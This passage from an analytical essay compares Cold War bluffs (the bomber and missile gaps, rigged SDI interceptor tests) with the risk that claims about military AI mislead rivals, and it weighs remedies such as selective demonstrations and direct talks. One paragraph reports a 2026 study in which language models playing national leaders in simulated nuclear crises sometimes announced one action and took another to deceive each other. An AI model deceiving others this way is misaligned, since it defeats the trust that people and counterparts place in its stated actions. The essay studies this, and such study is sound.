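Researchers can use declassified records to compare what the Soviet Union appeared to have in the 1950s with what it actually had. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* describes a 1955 air display at which the Soviets apparently flew the same ten Bison heavy bombers past the reviewing stand more than once. Observers thought they had seen at least 20. Since some aircraft are always under repair, analysts could assume the Soviets had up to 40, when they probably had ten.

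The trick worked partly because the United States was building long-range bombers, and its analysts assumed that the Soviet Union would build them in large numbers too. They overestimated Soviet production until 1958. The Soviets built fewer than 100 Bisons and concentrated on missiles.

Belief in the bombers led Congress to add about $900 million to the Air Force's budget in 1956, largely for more B-52s. That July, U-2 spy planes photographed nine Soviet bomber bases and found no Bisons. According to an account on the C&E Museum site, this evidence let the White House refuse further Air Force requests for B-52s. But officials couldn't reveal where the new figures came from, so the controversy continued. Arms Control Wonk's *The Bomber Gap* (2012) says President Eisenhower took heavy criticism for playing down threats he believed were inflated.

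The missile gap was a much bigger error. After Sputnik in 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of turning out missiles like sausages. Two declassified records, the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate* and *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), contain American agencies' 1960 forecasts. The Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) contains the new estimate of September 1961.

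| Estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles ready to launch in 1961 |
|---|---|
| Joint forecast, early 1960 | 140 to 200 |
| CIA forecast, 1960 | 150 |
| Army and Navy forecast, 1960 | 50 |
| Air Force forecast, 1960 | 200 |
| New joint estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | About 50 |
| Historians' usual count | 4, or 6 with the test range |

The joint forecast was between 23 and 50 times too high. Soviet boasts were one reason. The 1961 estimate observed that Soviet propaganda had "assiduously cultivated an image of great ICBM strength". American analysts also had few photographs of possible missile sites, and the Air Force stood to benefit if the threat looked large.

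John Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the missile gap, the claim that the Soviet Union was ahead of the United States in long-range missiles. By the time his administration knew that the United States was ahead, it was already expanding the American force, which eventually included 1,000 Minuteman missiles. There were other arguments for that number, so the Soviet bluff explains only part of it.

In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, made American superiority public in a speech. This ended the bluff, but a year later Khrushchev put shorter-range missiles in Cuba. Historians disagree about how much he did this to make up for his shortage of long-range missiles. The real Soviet force then grew quickly. A later estimate, also published by the Office of the Historian, was for 205 to 235 launchers by mid-1964, and by 1972 there were about 1,500. The American buildup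 may have contributed to this growth, but according to the 1961 estimate, Soviet leaders had wanted several hundred missiles all along.

The bomber and missile gaps are good evidence that inflated claims can make a rival arm faster, but little evidence that such claims cause an early attack, since the United States didn't start a war to close either gap.

Rivals can also make the opposite error and dismiss a true warning. In 1950, China sent word through the Indian ambassador that it would intervene in Korea if American troops crossed into the North. Many American officials thought China was bluffing, the troops crossed, and China entered the war. The warning concerned China's intentions rather than its weapons, but it was hard to judge for the same reason, because a false warning can be worded identically to a true one.

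### The Strategic Defense Initiative

President Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) is a closer parallel to military AI because much of the technology it required did not exist. In March 1983 Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The plans that followed included lasers and interceptors in space.

On June 10, 1984, after three failures, an Army interceptor destroyed a dummy warhead high above the Pacific. The project had begun before Reagan's speech, but the hit made missile defense look more practical. In August 1993 the New York Times reported, citing former officials, that the Army had rigged the test to deceive the Soviet Union and had also misled Congress.

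Defense Secretary Les Aspin investigated and concluded that the hit was real, but confirmed that there had been a plan to deceive Moscow in the earlier tests. If an interceptor came close but missed, explosives on the target were to go off and make it look like a hit. The early interceptors missed by too much, and officials dropped the plan before the successful test. In 1994 GAO found that the records supported Aspin's account. It also found that engineers had made the target easier to detect, partly by heating it before launch.

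The available evidence suggests that the 1984 hit was not faked. But hitting a specially warmed target proves much less than hitting an enemy warhead surrounded by decoys. Soviet observers couldn't have known from a distance how much help the interceptor had received. Members of Congress, who decided whether to pay for more tests, had the same problem, even though their own side had planned the deception.

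Moscow reacted to SDI in 1985 by approving a large set of missile defense and space weapons programs, but Soviet design bureaus had already wanted many of them and used SDI to argue for funding. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, describes this in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017), which tests the common claim that SDI frightened the Soviet Union into spending itself to collapse. He used papers kept by Vitaly Katayev, an arms specialist on the Communist Party's central staff. Soviet specialists also concluded within a few years that they could defeat an American shield with countermeasures that cost far less than the shield.

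Podvig finds little support for the idea that responding to SDI ruined the Soviet economy. SDI probably did make arms control harder for a time. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing on deep nuclear cuts but couldn't agree on limits to SDI testing. In early 1987, Gorbachev stopped insisting on SDI limits as a condition for a treaty on medium-range missiles, and the two leaders signed one that December.

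The papers don't settle every question about SDI's influence. Some former officials on both sides have credited it with hastening the Soviet decline, and a program can affect leaders' confidence without changing budgets much. But the papers record what Soviet institutions did at the time, while people who wrote memoirs after the Soviet collapse were explaining an outcome they already knew. The papers also show that a rival's weapons makers may use a threat they don't believe in to get money, which is a reason for caution about the Chinese proposals for lasers.

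### Whether AI makes bluff and misjudgment more likely

The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that states sometimes fight because each knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't and has a reason to misrepresent them. AI seems likely to make this problem worse. Michael Horowitz pointed out in 2019 that a remotely piloted weapon and an autonomous one can look the same because the difference is in the software. This makes it easy for a state to claim better software than it has.

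An army with good software may also be unable to prove it safely. If it shows that its drones can find camouflaged tanks, a rival can study the footage and learn which camouflage fails. If it lets the rival watch the drones work under jamming, the rival learns which jammers to improve. It may therefore stay quiet while a bluffing army, which has no such capabilities to reveal, gives an impressive demonstration.

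In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), a study of secret Cold War capabilities, Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long argue that whether a state reveals a capability depends on how well its rival could counter it and whether the state has others to replace it. Software can be unusually easy to replace, so revealing it may do less harm. Suppose Heron finds 80 percent of vehicles, and a demonstration helps the rival design camouflage that cuts this to 40 percent. If retraining restores the rate to 75 percent within two months, and the rival needs a year to issue new camouflage, the army has lost little from the demonstration. But if the camouflage exploits a limit of the camera that no retraining can fix, the demonstration was a serious mistake.

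War can also reveal a capability without any announcement. The 2026 strikes on Iran were enough to convince people that Maven could support a large number of attacks in a day, though rivals still don't know how many of its detections were right. If everyone learns that claims about AI are easy to make, exaggerated claims will frighten fewer people, but true ones will also deter fewer people.

The danger of announcements misleading rivals should be greatest for AI that is new, not yet used in war and easy to counter once seen. Drone swarms operating under jamming fit that description better than planning software does.

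Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer reported in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023) on a crisis game with 580 players. Some teams had a secret cyber weapon that worked against the enemy's nuclear command system, and some learned that their own system was vulnerable. Worry about this vulnerability did not push teams to use nuclear weapons immediately. The greater danger came from teams that trusted their cyber weapon too much and attacked the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively. Military AI, like cyber weapons, is hidden and hard to test on a real opponent. If the result carries over, inflated claims about AI may be more dangerous when the force making them believes them than when a rival does.

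*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a war game set in a future crisis in which several countries had autonomous weapons. Some players changed how much autonomy their machines had in order to signal resolve. The machines' speed also led to unintended escalation, and the researchers thought crewed forces might deter better than uncrewed ones. One game can only suggest such effects. Amy Zegart's survey of 259 foreign military officers suggests otherwise about deterrence. It found that drones can signal resolve, because a country can afford to keep using them for a long time.

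In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models play national leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. On each turn a model could announce one action and take another, and the models sometimes tried to deceive each other this way. The study doesn't show how people would judge an announcement about AI, and newer models may behave differently. Its findings matter mainly if military staffs start using such models to interpret a rival's signals.

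None of these studies directly tests the effect of a record of missed targets. In a better experiment, researchers would give many teams of officers the same announcement of 3,000 drones, tell half of them that the announcing army met its last three targets and the other half that it missed them, and compare how many teams in each half attack. The difference would show how much a record of missed targets weakens deterrence.

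### Possible remedies

In a selective demonstration, an army shows what a system does without showing how. It could invite foreign officers to choose where to hide 20 vehicles, let its drones search for them, and publish only the number found. Because the visitors pick the hiding places, this would be much better evidence than a flypast of ten bombers. However, the visitors would know which vehicles the drones missed. The army could reduce this risk by using last year's software, but then rivals would have to guess how much better this year's is. Gilpatric's speech is also a warning that correcting a rival's false picture may lead the rival to do something else that is dangerous.

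An army could also announce equipment only after units have it. This would protect its credibility and give rivals no public date to beat. But Hicks and Sherman wanted an early announcement partly to stop officials from delaying the program, and a secret target would not have stopped them. A compromise is to announce the purpose early and the number later.

Shared definitions would prevent some simple misunderstandings. Americans use "domain" for land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, for example, but Solen found that the PLA sometimes uses it for a geographic area. An American who reads that China wants an "all-domain" army might think of connected networks when the author meant an army that can fight far from home. "Fielded" is ambiguous too. One objection is that both sides benefit from vague words. They may also agree on a definition and then describe their own systems falsely, because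 a definition provides no means of inspection.

Direct military talks let each side ask what the other meant, but they are easy to break off. Beijing suspended several military channels with Washington in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The two presidents agreed to restore them only in November 2023. A year later, they affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side had to disclose what its software could do, which probably made the statement easier to agree on.

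Talks about numbers and performance would be harder, because an officer who exaggerates in public can also exaggerate in a meeting. Talks are more promising on narrow questions where both sides want to be believed. If an American drone crosses into Chinese airspace during a crisis, for example, both governments may want to establish quickly that it lost its link and wasn't following an order. Even then, the Chinese officer on the phone would have to decide whether to believe that explanation.
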